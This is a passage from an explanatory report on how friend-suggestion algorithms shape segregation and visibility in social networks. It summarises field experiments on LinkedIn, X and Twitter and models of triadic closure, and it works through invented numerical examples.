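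Chetty and colleagues use "friending bias" in a statistical sense that does not imply prejudice. A school can have a high bias simply because it teaches its stronger and weaker pupils separately. For poorer people, the bias averaged 0.17 in neighbourhoods and −0.03 in religious groups. Members of religious groups had much more bias in other settings than in their congregations, so the difference comes from the setting and not just from who joins. Bias was also higher in larger groups.

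The school data also provide causal evidence, because the share of pupils from rich families varies largely by chance from one year group to the next. When the share of pupils from the richest fifth of families was 10 percentage points higher, the share of friends from those families among pupils from the poorest fifth was 8.9 points higher. The effect was weaker in schools with more friending bias. Comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school gave a similar result. For a platform, this suggests that a more mixed candidate pool would produce more cross-group ties, but that the increase would be smaller where people already tend to pass over the other group.

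The study uses Facebook friendships as a proxy for real ones, and it can't show what the platform contributed. If People You May Know suggested richer classmates mainly to richer users, the resulting friendships would count as friending bias. The half of the gap attributed to friending bias therefore includes everything that happens after people join the same group, including any effect of the suggestions.

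### Refused requests

Separating refusal from the other causes requires an experiment that holds the pool, the suggestions and the requests constant. Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill did this in *LinkedOut?* (2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025), using more than 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles of young men who had recently graduated in business. The profiles came in pairs with the same CV, one with a photo of a Black man and the other with a photo of a White man. An AI image generator made the photos, and an algorithm changed skin tone and facial features but not expression, hair or clothing. The names were about equally common among Black and White men, so only the photo signalled race.

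The researchers chose people to contact from LinkedIn's own suggestions. They collected about 150 suggestions for each profile, pooled them by state and assigned people from the pool at random. Nearly 20,000 users each received one request from a Black profile and one from a White profile, four weeks apart. Because the assignment was random, any difference in whom LinkedIn suggested to Black and White users could not affect the comparison.

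Users accepted 23 percent of the requests from Black profiles and 26 percent of those from White profiles. The researchers put the relative gap at 13 percent. The gap appeared in the first week and hardly changed as the profiles gained connections. The researchers argue against the explanation that users meet more White people in daily life and so more easily mistake a White stranger for someone they know. One reason they give is that they found no evidence of a smaller gap among users from counties with more Black residents or universities with more Black students.

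The gap varied with the receiver's gender and age. Women accepted Black profiles 4.3 points less often than White ones, and men 1.9 points less often. Younger users had a gap of 4.7 points, compared with 2.2 among older users. The labour economists and discrimination researchers the team surveyed had predicted the opposite for both gender and age. This is a good reason for a platform to measure acceptance by group instead of guessing.

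Black receivers also accepted Black profiles less often, by 1.3 points, although only about 6 percent of the receivers were Black and the estimate is compatible with no gap. They clearly did not favour Black profiles as much as White receivers favoured White ones. This differs from homophily, in which each group prefers its own. The pattern would not show up in a single figure for cross-group requests, because some of the refused requests went from Black senders to Black receivers. Acceptance rates should therefore be reported separately for each combination of sender's group and receiver's group.

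A refusal gap of this size has a modest effect on mixing in one round. On the invented platform, it would lower the cross-group share from 42 to 39 percent if it applied to every cross-group request and nothing else reduced mixing. The gap matters more if the ranker learns from the refusals, since the cut-off can then magnify the difference, and the effect may build up over repeated rounds. The gap also matters for the people refused, as White profiles ended the first part of the experiment with about 26 connections and Black profiles with about 23.

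In the second part, the researchers swapped the photos on half of the profiles, so that Black and White profiles had comparable networks on average, and asked the connections for career advice. About 21 percent replied, with no meaningful difference by the profile's race. Black profiles' disadvantage came almost entirely from having fewer connections to ask. Without the swap, a White profile would have received an estimated 5.4 replies on average and a Black profile 4.3.

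The experiment covered only men, and the profiles began with no connections. Most requests that follow a friend-of-friend suggestion show the name of a mutual friend, which could make people pay more or less attention to the sender's race.

### The pull of a common contact

A common contact could itself influence the reply, or it could simply indicate that two people share interests and places. Observational data can't easily distinguish the two. In *The invisible handshake*, Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025) randomised the common contact on X. They created human-looking accounts that followed ordinary users, some of whom followed back. They then found people who followed one of those users but had no other link to the created accounts, and had a created account follow each of them.

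For some of these people, the created account kept its link to the user they followed, so X showed that user on its profile as a mutual connection. For others, the researchers first broke the link with a brief block, so no mutual connection appeared. People in further comparison groups got a follow from a different created account that shared no contacts with them.

In *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, Mosleh, Eckles and Rand found that a common contact raised the chance of a follow-back by 35 percent, which they attribute specifically to the small cue on the profile. The effect was larger when the person had interacted more with the common contact. But it was much smaller than earlier observational studies would suggest, so much of the triadic closure in ordinary networks probably comes from shared interests and repeated chances to meet.

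Showing common contacts can produce a gap between groups even if nobody cares about group membership. Suppose 80 percent of own-group requests come with a visible common contact but only 50 percent of cross-group requests do, as might happen in a network that is already segregated. If a visible common contact raises acceptance by 35 percent for everyone, receivers will accept cross-group requests about 8 percent less often than own-group requests. That is most of the loss at the acceptance stage in the invented funnel. An operator who compared only requests with the same number of common contacts would not find this gap. The 35 percent figure comes from one-way follows by unknown accounts, and the effect on mutual friendships might be different.

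The platform decides whether to display such cues, and some evidence suggests that displaying them affects who gains ties. In a field experiment at a conference, reported in *Micro-Structural Foundations of Network Inequality*, De Vaan and Wang (2019) made opportunities to meet friends of friends highly visible to some attendees and obscured them for others. The tendency of well-connected people to become even more central nearly vanished when these opportunities were obscured. It is unclear from this result whether obscuring them also made ties more mixed. In *Emergent structures of attention on social media*, Smith, Green and colleagues (2025) found that amplification, which puts some accounts in front of more people, contributes to the closing of triads.

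### When a preference on one attribute segregates another

An operator who looks at one attribute at a time can also misread any stage of the funnel. Eminente, Omodei and Starnini (2026) showed in *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* that a preference about gender alone can segregate a network by race, an effect they call induced segregation.

Their illustration is a simulated school of 60 students, 45 percent of them Black and 55 percent White. Women make up 92 percent of the Black students and 16 percent of the White students, so there are about 25 Black women, 2 Black men, 5 White women and 28 White men. Nobody has a racial preference, but two students of the same gender are 24 times as likely to become friends as a man and a woman. Because most of the other women are Black, a Black woman's female friends will mostly be Black too. Friendships that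 cross racial lines make up 23 percent of the total, compared with 49 percent expected by chance. The Coleman index for race, calculated for the whole network, is about 0.53, and an analyst who looked only at race would read it as a strong racial preference.

In the model, the chance of a tie is proportional to the product of one term for each attribute. When each attribute divides the population in half, the index for race has a simple form:

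Index for race = (α + βs) / (1 + αβs)

Here α is the racial preference and β the gender preference. Each runs from −1 (people prefer the other group) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (complete preference for one's own). The number s measures how closely race and gender are aligned, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when one racial group is all women and the other all men. If s is 0, the index equals the racial preference. If women make up three-quarters of one racial group and one-quarter of the other, s is 0.25. A weak racial preference of 0.1 and a gender preference of 0.6 then give an index of about 0.25, more than half of which comes from gender.

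Eminente and colleagues tested the model on friendships in 139 school classes in England, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, using survey data collected in 2011 and 2012. In place of race, they used migration background, meaning that the student or a parent was born abroad. In every class, a model with both migration background and sex described who befriended whom better than one with migration background alone. Adding migration background to a model with sex alone helped in only 74 classes. Some classes had as few as 20 students, so a weak preference about migration background could have gone undetected in the other 65.

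The researchers estimated the preferences more closely in the 69 classes that their simple version of the model fitted well. The origin-only model gave a stronger preference for one's own origin group than the two-attribute model did, and the difference grew as origin and sex became more closely aligned. The difference was close to what the formula predicted in most classes, but much smaller in three. Because origin and sex were only moderately aligned in these schools, the data show that the mechanism exists but not that it is usually as strong as in the simulated school.

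A similar effect may account for part of the friending bias between richer and poorer Americans. Chetty and colleagues found more of this bias in racially diverse schools. One possible explanation they gave is that pupils from different social classes in those schools often differ in race as well.

An operator who misjudges the cause of a gap may choose a remedy that fails. If the simulated school were a platform, an operator worried about race might show Black women more White students. But 28 of the 33 White students are men, whom the women would mostly ignore, and the operator could then mistake the poor response for further evidence of a racial preference. Suggesting the five White women would work much better, though five people could add only a limited number of ties.

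The operator can detect the problem by calculating the cross-group share separately for pairs of the same gender. Among the 30 women in the simulated school, 125 of the 435 possible pairs (29 percent) cross racial lines, and so do about 29 percent of the friendships between women in the model. There is therefore no racial gap within each gender. The operator can run the same check on suggestions shown, requests and replies.

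The make-up of the candidate pool can also create a gap. In another simulated school, race and gender were unrelated and students had no racial preference, so there was no racial segregation. Some ways of dividing the students into two classes raised the average index for race to as much as 0.6, because they aligned race with gender inside the classes. A platform that draws candidates from employers or university courses might create a similar gap without using race.

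The model leaves out triadic closure, and its tests split existing classes only on paper, so they don't show what students do after a real reassignment. It also covers only two attributes, each with two groups. Language, occupation or age could induce segregation by ethnicity just as gender does in the example, so a gap that remains within each gender may still arise without any preference about ethnicity.

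## Predicting what repeated suggestions do to segregation

After an operator has traced a gap to its sources, a short calculation shows whether more friend-of-friend suggestions are likely to narrow or widen it. Published models differ mainly in a few terms of this calculation, which helps explain why they reach opposite conclusions.

### Friends of friends are more mixed than friends

Suppose a network has two groups of equal size, and 80 percent of each person's friends belong to that person's own group. The platform picks one of the viewer's friends at random and suggests a random friend of that person. There is an 80 percent chance that the chosen friend is in the viewer's group, and 20 percent of that friend's friends are in the other group, so 16 percent of all suggestions are cross-group suggestions made this way. There is a 20 percent chance that the chosen friend is in the other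 group, where 80 percent of that friend's friends also belong, which adds another 16 percent. In total, 32 percent of suggestions are cross-group, compared with 20 percent of existing friendships.

The same steps give a general rule for two groups:

Cross-group share of friends of friends = cross-group share of friends × (own-group share in one group + own-group share in the other)

In the example, the cross-group share among friends of friends is 20 percent × (0.8 + 0.8) = 32 percent. In the 100-person network with a 70/30 split used earlier to compare measures, members of A have 17 percent of their friends in B, but 24 percent of their friends of friends. For members of B, the shares from A are 40 and 57 percent. Without homophily, the two own-group shares add up to 1, so friends of friends have the same group mix as friends. The relative increase in the cross-group share from friends to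 friends of friends grows with homophily.

The rule treats everyone in a group as having the same mix of friends. If half the people had only own-group friends and the other half had 60 percent own-group friends, the average would still be 80 percent, but only 24 percent of friends of friends would be cross-group. People whose friends all belong to one group can introduce only members of that group, as Ed did in Bea's network. Counting the actual candidates is therefore better than relying on the average. The rule also ignores that some friends of friends are already the viewer's friends. In a dense network, leaving out these existing friends makes the pool more mixed, since most of them belong to the viewer's own group.

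### How strong a preference cancels the gain

Cross-group suggestions change the network only if they turn into ties. Let r be how many times as often an own-group candidate becomes a friend as a cross-group candidate does. In the 80 percent network:

Cross-group share of new ties = 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.68 × r)

If r is 1, the share is 32 percent. If r is about 1.9, the share falls to 20 percent, the same as in the existing network. The table shows what happens over time if everyone replaces a tenth of their friendships in each round with new ones from friend-of-friend suggestions.

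| r | Cross-group share at the start | After ten rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 24% | 37% |
| 2 | 20% | 19% | Falls towards 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 14% | Falls towards 0 |

The threshold depends on how segregated the network already is. The gain disappears when r = 2h² / (h² + (1 − h)²), where h is the own-group share of ties. The threshold is 1.38 when h is 60 percent, 1.69 at 70 percent and 1.98 at 90 percent, and it never exceeds 2. An r of 1.5 would make the 80 percent network more mixed but a 60 percent network more segregated, and both would move towards 63 percent own-group ties. The threshold is lower when friend circles are uneven, falling from 1.88 to 1.26 in the variant where half the people have only own-group friends.

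People's own choices alone may well keep r below the threshold. In Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill's LinkedIn experiment, receivers accepted White men's requests about 1.13 times as often as Black men's. But r covers every step from the candidate pool to the tie, including the platform's ranking. In the invented funnel of the previous section, own-group suggestions were 1.2 times as likely to become ties once viewers saw them, but own-group candidates were 2.6 times as likely to get all the way from the pool to a tie. That network had a 70/30 split, like the 100-person network. If its friendships were also as mixed, the threshold would be about 1.6 for viewers in A and 2.0 for viewers in B, so the ranking would cause suggestions that would otherwise reduce segregation to increase it.

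### What ranking by mutual friends adds

Platforms rarely suggest a friend of a friend at random. Many favour candidates who share several friends with the viewer, and this alone can use up the gain. Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, give the expected number of mutual friends for each kind of pair. With two groups of n people, where two members of the same group are friends with probability p and two members of different groups with probability q, the numbers are roughly:

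Own-group pair: n × (p² + q²)

Cross-group pair: n × 2pq

Suppose a network has 10,000 people, split equally between two groups, and each person has 40 own-group and 10 cross-group friends. The probability of friendship is then 0.008 for an own-group pair (p) and 0.002 for a cross-group pair (q). Own-group pairs have 0.34 mutual friends on average, compared with 0.16 for cross-group pairs. The more mutual friends the platform requires for a suggestion, the more likely own-group pairs are to qualify relative to cross-group pairs.

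| Mutual friends required | Candidates per viewer | Cross-group share |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | About 2,170 | 34% |
| At least 2 | About 290 | 20% |
| At least 3 | About 28 | 11% |

A platform that suggested only people with three or more mutual friends would make this network more segregated even if nobody cared about group membership. The calculation assumes that ties within each group form at random. In real networks, people with many mutual friends often share a school or workplace, so the group mix of the top suggestions depends on how mixed those schools and workplaces are.

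### Two models of triadic closure

In their simplest model, Abebe and colleagues start from a network like the one above and close one randomly chosen open triangle, connecting two people who share a friend but are not yet friends. They prove that in large networks this raises the cross-group share of ties if and only if the network has homophily. The result holds for any number of groups, including groups of unequal size. The model corresponds to the friend-of-friend calculation with r equal to 1, because every open triangle is equally likely to close.

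They obtain a similar result for a network that grows. Each newcomer makes S friends in their own group and D in the other, and then F more among the friends of those friends. With two groups, the cross-group share of all ties settles at:

Long-run cross-group share = (D + (1 − α)F) / (S + D + 2(1 − α)F)

Here α is the share of the F friends whom the newcomer meets through own-group friends. If newcomers make eight own-group and two cross-group friends directly, 20 percent of their friends are cross-group. If they make only four own-group friends and one cross-group friend directly and meet the other five through those friends, with α at 0.8, the cross-group share rises to 29 percent.

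The researchers tested this model on citations, treating papers as people and fields of study as groups. They used more than 1.5 million computing and mathematics papers from 2015 to 2020, sorted into six clusters of fields. In every cluster except artificial intelligence, the share of citations between fields approached the value the model predicted. Triadic closure accounted for only 3 to 5 percent of the mixing. The data support the growth model, but they can't show whether people close cross-group triangles as readily as own-group ones, because an author who follows up a reference can cite that paper without its authors' consent.

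*Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) assumes that they do not. In its model, a randomly chosen person considers a candidate, who is a friend of a friend with probability c and otherwise a random member. The person accepts an own-group candidate with probability s and a cross-group candidate with probability 1 − s, and drops a random old tie after forming each new one. Triadic closure usually amplifies homophily when the groups are of similar size. If all candidates are friends of friends, the groups separate completely once s reaches two-thirds, where people are twice as likely to accept an own-group candidate as a cross-group one. This ratio is the ceiling on r in the calculation above.

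Abebe and colleagues reran this model with one change. They kept the preference for random candidates but removed it for friends of friends, on the grounds that triadic closure should describe the pull of a mutual friend and nothing else. The effect of closure then reversed. Solving both versions for equal groups and an s of 0.8, so that people accept own-group candidates four times as often, gives these results:

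| Candidates | Preference among friends of friends | Long-run cross-group share |
|---|---|---|
| All random members | Not applicable | 20% |
| Half random members, half friends of friends | Four to one, as for random members | 12% |
| Half random members, half friends of friends | None | 32% |

The two papers therefore agree on the mechanics but disagree about behaviour. A platform can measure that behaviour, because its logs record how often own-group and cross-group suggestions succeed. Given the LinkedIn experiment, assuming no preference is probably too optimistic, and a four-to-one preference is far above what that experiment found.

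Asikainen and colleagues also estimated the preferences that would produce real networks. Among political blogs in 2005, the links imply that bloggers favoured their own side about ten to one if they chose from random candidates, but only about two to one if all links came from triadic closure. For two graduation classes on Facebook at the University of Pennsylvania, the ratio falls from about 2.9 to 1.8. For men and women in a mobile phone network, it is between 1.1 and 1.25 either way. An operator who inferred people's preferences directly from a segregated network could severely overestimate them. The estimates assume that each network had stopped changing and that no other process affected it, which is doubtful for a young site like Facebook in 2005.

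The model can also produce a core and a periphery, which the share of cross-group ties alone would not reveal. When 90 percent of candidates are friends of friends and s is between 0.56 and 0.70, one of two equal groups becomes a core with mostly internal ties. Members of the other group connect mainly to the core, even though they prefer their own group, because most of the people they meet through friends belong to the core. Chance can decide which group becomes the core. Homophily rises within a few replacements per tie, but the core takes hundreds to form, so a platform might see only the early stage. Once formed, the structure can persist after preferences weaken, which is why the researchers recommend intervening early.

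### Who gains visibility

Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau of Columbia University modelled visibility instead of mixing. *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), a summary on the computing blog The Morning Paper, describes their model. People join one at a time, and each has the same fixed probability, below one-half, of belonging to the minority. A newcomer either picks an existing member at random or copies one of another member's links, which favours people who are already popular. The newcomer always links to the person picked if they share a group, but only some of the time if they don't. In the version with suggestions, some newcomers instead follow two links from a random member and consider whoever they reach.

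The minority receives less than its population share of links even without suggestions. Suggestions reduce its share further, and the shortfall grows towards the top of the popularity ranking. The researchers call this an algorithmic glass ceiling. Abebe and colleagues found the reverse for a related measure, centrality, which is higher for people with well-connected friends. In their model, closing a random triangle raises the minority's average centrality relative to the majority's. One likely reason for the difference is again acceptance, which favours the newcomer's own group in the Columbia model but is neutral in the other. Another is that two-step walks often end at popular people, because more links lead to them.

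The Columbia team also used data on 550,000 Instagram users from before the site suggested accounts. *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018), the university's account of the study, reports that 54 percent of the users were women. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, and women were 1.1 times as likely to engage with other women. The team then simulated two common algorithms, one based on the number of common contacts and the other on two-step walks.

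Women were probably 48 percent of the people with at least ten connections, and 36 and 30 percent of those whom the algorithms would recommend at least ten times. The article describes these figures as percentages of women, but the matching figures for men and women before any suggestions, 52 and 48, add up to 100, which suggests that they are shares of everyone who reached ten. Among the 0.1 percent most often recommended, the figure was 26 or 28 percent. The minority model doesn't apply directly here, since men were the smaller group and, as Stoica (2020) notes in a set of slides, still held most of the best-connected positions. The Morning Paper attributes men's advantage to their stronger preference for their own gender.

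The Instagram result is a prediction from a single snapshot. No one saw or accepted these suggestions, and the simulation did not feed them back into the network. The result also provides little evidence about mixing.

Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Link recommendations*, added the missing feedback by simulating repeated recommendations. They generated networks of 1,000 people with one-way links, with a minority of 30 percent in most runs, and varied how strongly each group preferred its own members. In each of 30 rounds, every person followed the account that the algorithm ranked first and dropped a random one. Someone with 30 links would lose about two-thirds of the original ones over the 30 rounds. They measured visibility as the minority's share of the top 10 percent by PageRank, a score that is higher for accounts followed by other high-scoring accounts.

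| Algorithm | Effect on the minority's visibility | Effect on ties when both groups strongly prefer their own |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised PageRank, Twitter's Who to Follow, counting two-step routes | Mostly none, with some falls, mainly where both groups prefer the other | More ties to the majority, from both groups |
| Matching people who follow the same accounts | Large changes in both directions | Slowly more ties within the minority |
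| Node2Vec, which matches people by their place in the network | Small changes in both directions | Slowly more ties within the minority |

The starting network mattered as much as the algorithm. When the minority's own-group preference was stronger than the majority's (0.9 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1), the algorithms in the first row also increased ties within the minority. A larger minority usually lost less visibility when the majority preferred the minority, but lost more under the first-row algorithms when both groups preferred their own.

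Everyone in these simulations accepts every suggestion and forms no other ties, so the changes come entirely from the algorithms. Counting two-step routes resembles ranking by mutual friends, which segregated the invented network even though preference played no part. The researchers didn't test the results on real data. Ferrara (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* includes the study, concludes more broadly that systems optimised for a narrow goal can concentrate visibility because of the structure of the network they work on.

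### Effects that outlast the suggestions

In a real network, people keep making friends by themselves while the platform makes suggestions, and each process affects the other. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, simulated both at once. They began with two groups of 50 people, and five people joined at every step. The network grew in three phases:

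- **Meeting strangers.** Each newcomer considers 100 random members and is more likely to connect with those who are similar.
- **Meeting friends.** The newcomer considers 100 friends of these new friends and connects with each with a probability of 5 percent.
- **Meeting recommendations.** While the platform makes suggestions, every member, old or new, receives them and accepts each with a probability of 50 percent in the main version.

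The researchers added the third phase to an older growth model. They turned suggestions on at step 50 and either stopped them at step 100 or 200 or left them on until step 400. One system suggested friends of friends with equal probability. The other favoured similar people, suggesting the most similar member about 80 percent of the time.

Friend-of-friend suggestions made the network less segregated than it would have been without suggestions, while similarity-based suggestions made it more segregated. Both effects shrank after the suggestions stopped.

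Friend-of-friend suggestions had a different effect on inequality in the number of friends. They reduced it at first, because they favoured popular people less than the rest of the model did. After the suggestions stopped, inequality rose above the level in the network without suggestions, because older members had gained many friends through suggestions, newcomers had far fewer, and the older members became a shrinking minority. This rise was smaller when people dropped an old friend for each suggested one they accepted.

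Suggestions also have an indirect effect through the friendships that people make unprompted. Suppose the platform suggests Finn to Bea and they become friends. Later Kit joins, befriends Bea and meets Finn through her. The platform never suggested Finn to Kit, but they would not have met this way if it had not suggested Finn to Bea. Zhang and colleagues call such ties mediated.

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers ran a third version of the network in which suggestions continued but newcomers could not meet anyone through a suggested tie. Invented figures for the cross-group share of ties show how the parts add up:

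| Network | Cross-group share |
|---|---|
| When suggestions begin | 40% |
| Later, without suggestions | 30% |
| Later, with suggestions but no mediated ties | 35% |
| Later, with suggestions and mediated ties | 38% |

The total effect is 38 minus 30, or 8 points. The direct effect is 35 minus 30, or 5 points, and the indirect effect is the remaining 3 points.

In the simulations, the longer the suggestion period lasted, the larger the share of mediated ties among the friendships newcomers made through friends. That share stayed constant after suggestions ended. About a third of the unmediated ties made through friends crossed group lines. The cross-group share was higher among mediated ties under friend-of-friend suggestions and lower under similarity-based ones, so the indirect effect reinforced the direct effect in both cases. Without mediated ties, the network returned to its natural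 path faster.

A formula by Abebe and colleagues suggests that such effects can fade slowly. Suppose a platform briefly changes the mix of newcomers' first friends. If newcomers make half their friends through other friends, and 80 percent of those through own-group friends, about a fifth of the effect remains when the network is ten times as old. Without friendships made through friends (triadic closure), a tenth would remain.

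Zhang and colleagues also tried a case in which a majority of 60 percent mostly befriended the minority, while the minority preferred its own members. Friend-of-friend suggestions made the majority more inward-looking and the minority much less inward-looking. Majority members were already friends with many of the minority members they might have met through friends, so the people left to suggest to them were mostly from the majority.

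The simulations are limited because people make friends only when they join or through suggestions, the networks are small and synthetic, and the suggestion systems are much simpler than LinkedIn's or VK's. They also don't show how large the delayed and indirect effects are on a real platform, although the mechanism requires only that people sometimes meet through a friend the platform suggested.

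### Choosing the baseline

A before-and-after comparison can also get the direction of the effect wrong. In the last table, the cross-group share fell from 40 to 38 percent after suggestions began, but it would have fallen to 30 percent without them. An operator who saw only the drop to 38 percent might conclude that suggestions slightly increased segregation.

Zhang and colleagues found this kind of reversal for clustering in their simulations. Clustering measures how often two friends of the same person are friends with each other. A before-and-after comparison suggested that similarity-based suggestions reduced clustering, but they had increased it relative to the network without suggestions. For friend-of-friend suggestions, the comparison gave roughly double the true effect. It would have been accurate for homophily, which would have stayed nearly constant without suggestions in their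 basic set-up. Comparing members of the same network who do and do not receive suggestions overstated the effect of similarity-based suggestions on homophily and understated that of friend-of-friend suggestions, even after a correction for members' influence on one another.

The conclusion also depends on the baseline in the 80 percent network, even when people have no preference. Friend-of-friend suggestions there produce ties that are 32 percent cross-group, which is more than the existing 20 percent but less than the 50 percent that random ties would give. Abebe and colleagues prove that in large networks with homophily, closing a random triangle always mixes the network less than adding a random tie.

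The effect has the opposite sign in their growth model because the baseline is different. When newcomers make all ten friends directly, with four own-group friends for every cross-group friend, the cross-group share is 20 percent. When they make half their friends through other friends, it rises to 29 percent. Compared with newcomers who chose all their friends at random, that would be a fall from 50 percent.

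Random ties are an unrealistic baseline for a platform, since few people befriend strangers without regard to group. A better baseline is the ties people would have made without the suggestions. In the example, friend-of-friend suggestions increase mixing if fewer than 32 percent of those ties would have been cross-group, and reduce it if more would have been. The same suggestions could therefore increase mixing among adults who would otherwise meet few people outside their group and reduce it among students at a mixed university.

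Suggested ties that would have formed anyway don't change the mix of ties within and between groups, but researchers can't identify them from a platform's logs. Zhang and colleagues can calculate the effect of suggestions only because they wrote the rules for how their model network grows. Those rules already let newcomers meet friends of friends without the platform's help.

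## What studies on live platforms have found

Platforms have tested changes to their friend suggestions on tens of millions of people, but few published studies measure cross-group ties. Most report how many ties people gained, how popular their new contacts were, or how many contacts two people already shared. These outcomes can be indirect signs of mixing, but any of them can change while the share of ties that cross groups stays the same.

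### More ties, especially for popular accounts

Twitter's launch of Who to Follow gives the best evidence that suggestions add ties people would not otherwise have formed. Twitter introduced the feature to all users over about a week starting July 30, 2010, and typically showed three accounts at a time. In *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, Su, Sharma and Goel (2016) compared the four weeks before the rollout with the four weeks after it. New follows rose 22 percent, from an average of 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day.

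The before-and-after comparison is more reliable than counting clicks on suggestions, because some people click on an account they were going to follow anyway, and others see a suggestion and follow the account later by another route. By this comparison, about 19 percent of the follows after the launch (1.8 million of 9.5 million) were additional. Twitter released no other major product at the time, and the increase remained after the researchers controlled for growth in the number of users and for the day of the week. However, no group of users went without suggestions, so the comparison can't rule out every other cause, and four weeks is too short to show whether the effect lasted.

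Popular accounts benefited most. Accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained new followers about 50 percent faster than before, while accounts with fewer than 10,000 gained them about 15 percent faster.

The researchers attributed this to how friend-of-friend suggestions work. Following a random link from the viewer to a friend, and then a random link from that friend, leads to an account with 10,000 followers about 100 times as often as to one with 100. They proved that, in a network whose links are otherwise random, an account's chance of being suggested is nearly proportional to its number of followers. Popular accounts also grow faster without suggestions, but less than in proportion to their followers, so suggestions shift growth towards the most popular accounts. Viewers were also much more likely to accept a suggestion of a popular account, perhaps because they recognised the name.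 Twitter no longer had its suggestion logs from 2010, so the data on suggestions and responses come from one week in October 2015.

A similar pattern had already appeared on SocialBlue, IBM's much smaller internal social network. Daly, Geyer and Millen (2010), in *The network effects of recommending social connections*, tested four algorithms there, each on a separate group of about 600 users. According to Su and colleagues, the friend-of-friend algorithm brought disproportionate gains to popular users. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells (2018), in *Enhancing Structural Diversity in Social Networks by Recommending Weak Ties*, report that the algorithms also differed in their effects on triadic closure and on how often people lay on the shortest path between others. Because all four algorithms ran in the same company, a change over time is less likely to explain the differences between them than to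 explain the increase on Twitter. Neither description of the results covers ties between men and women or between ethnic groups.

A hypothetical example shows how a popularity effect could widen gender gaps. Suppose that, of every 100 new follows, 60 go to small accounts and 40 to very large ones. Women receive half of the follows to small accounts but only 30 percent of those to large accounts, for a total of 42. Suggestions then raise follows to small accounts by 15 percent and follows to large accounts by 50 percent, as on Twitter. Small accounts now gain 69 follows, of which 34.5 go to women, and large accounts gain 60, of which 18 go to women. Women receive 52.5 of the 129 follows, a quarter more than before, but their share has fallen from 42 to 41 percent.

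The example does not measure mixing between groups. If half of the people following others are women and nobody pays attention to gender, half of all follows cross gender lines before and after the suggestions. The Twitter and IBM results therefore suggest that friend-of-friend suggestions make groups with few popular members less visible, but do not show how the suggestions affect cross-group ties.

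### Closer contacts, but more variety between people

In *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, Aiello and Barbieri (2017) analysed how 170 million personal networks grew on Tumblr, a blogging site with one-way follows, and Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They had data on which ties began with a suggestion for Tumblr but not for Flickr, so only the Tumblr results can show how suggested and unprompted ties differ.

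The Tumblr data covered almost 7 billion follows among 130 million blogs. For follows made after January 2015, the researchers could match the log of displayed suggestions with the log of new follows. They counted a follow as recommended if it came shortly after the suggestion appeared, so the count may include follows that would have happened anyway.

The typical recommended blog had about ten times as many followers as the typical blog that people followed unprompted. It was also closer to the user's existing contacts. The researchers measured closeness by comparing the blogs that the user follows with the blogs that follow the new contact, and calculating the share of all these blogs that appear in both sets. The median share was four times as high for recommended follows as for unprompted ones. Recommended contacts were also much less likely to have no links to the user's other contacts.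 The exceptions were probably mostly suggestions based only on the topics a user had chosen. These accounted for about 27 percent of recommended follows.

In a segregated network, this closeness would probably lower the cross-group share. In the invented network of 10,000 people described earlier, requiring three mutual friends instead of one cut the cross-group share of candidates from 34 to 11 percent. The Tumblr data don't include the bloggers' gender or ethnicity, so they can't show whether the cross-group share fell there too.

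Aiello and Barbieri also found that suggestions increased diversity, but they meant variety between people rather than within one person's network. They formed about 25,000 groups of users who had joined within 30 days of one another and whose first one to five contacts were identical and in the same order. Some members of each group then followed a recommended blog, and the others chose their next blog unprompted. On average, these next contacts were more varied among the people who followed a recommendation.

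The measure of variety is 0 if everyone follows the same blog next and 1 if everyone follows a different one. If four of eight people follow the same blog and the other four each follow a different one, it is 0.67. One possible reason for the higher score among people who took suggestions is that Tumblr reshuffles its shortlist whenever the page refreshes, so similar people see different blogs. These people may also have differed from the others in ways that the matching missed. A high score does not require ties between groups. If eight women each follow a different woman, the score is 1, but no tie crosses gender lines.

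On both sites, people formed the backbone of their networks in their first month and with their first 50 to 100 contacts. Suggestions at sign-up may therefore matter more than later ones.

A randomised experiment on Kwai, a short-video app from the Chinese company Kuaishou, provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. *People You May Know* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that friend suggestions made users' personal networks larger, denser, more reciprocal and "more diversified", and these effects accumulated over time. Users also posted, watched and interacted more.

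In this experiment, men responded more favourably than women. Responses were also more favourable among younger people, city dwellers and people who had just begun to build a network. But the gender recorded in this comparison is the viewer's, not that of the person the viewer connected with, so the stronger response among men could mean more ties between men and women or more ties among men. A network can also become more diversified without gaining any ties between men and women, for example by adding contacts from new social circles.

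### Varying the suggestions that new users see

Twitter has also tested whether it could make new users' networks more varied. In *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*, Su, Kamath and colleagues (2019) tested whether people with more varied networks were more likely to keep using the site. They sampled 4.2 million people who joined Twitter in 2016 and changed the order of the suggestions that some of them saw during sign-up.

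The researchers treated two accounts as similar if many of the same people followed both:

Similarity = followers in common / √(followers of one account × followers of the other)

If one account has 100 followers, another has 400 and they share 20, their similarity is 20 / 200, or 0.1. For each new user, the researchers sorted the candidates into clusters of similar accounts. They then assigned users at random to one of four versions:

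| Version | Twenty suggestions at the top of the list |
|---|---|
| High similarity | All from the largest cluster |
| Medium similarity | Ten from each of the two largest clusters |
| Low similarity | Seven, seven and six from the three largest clusters |
| Control | Twitter's usual suggestions |

Only about 500,000 people, or 12 percent of the sample, had enough candidates for all the versions. When Twitter had data on few of someone's contacts, most of that person's candidates usually belonged to a single large cluster. Varying the suggestions may therefore be hardest for people with the fewest contacts, unless the platform widens the candidate pool.

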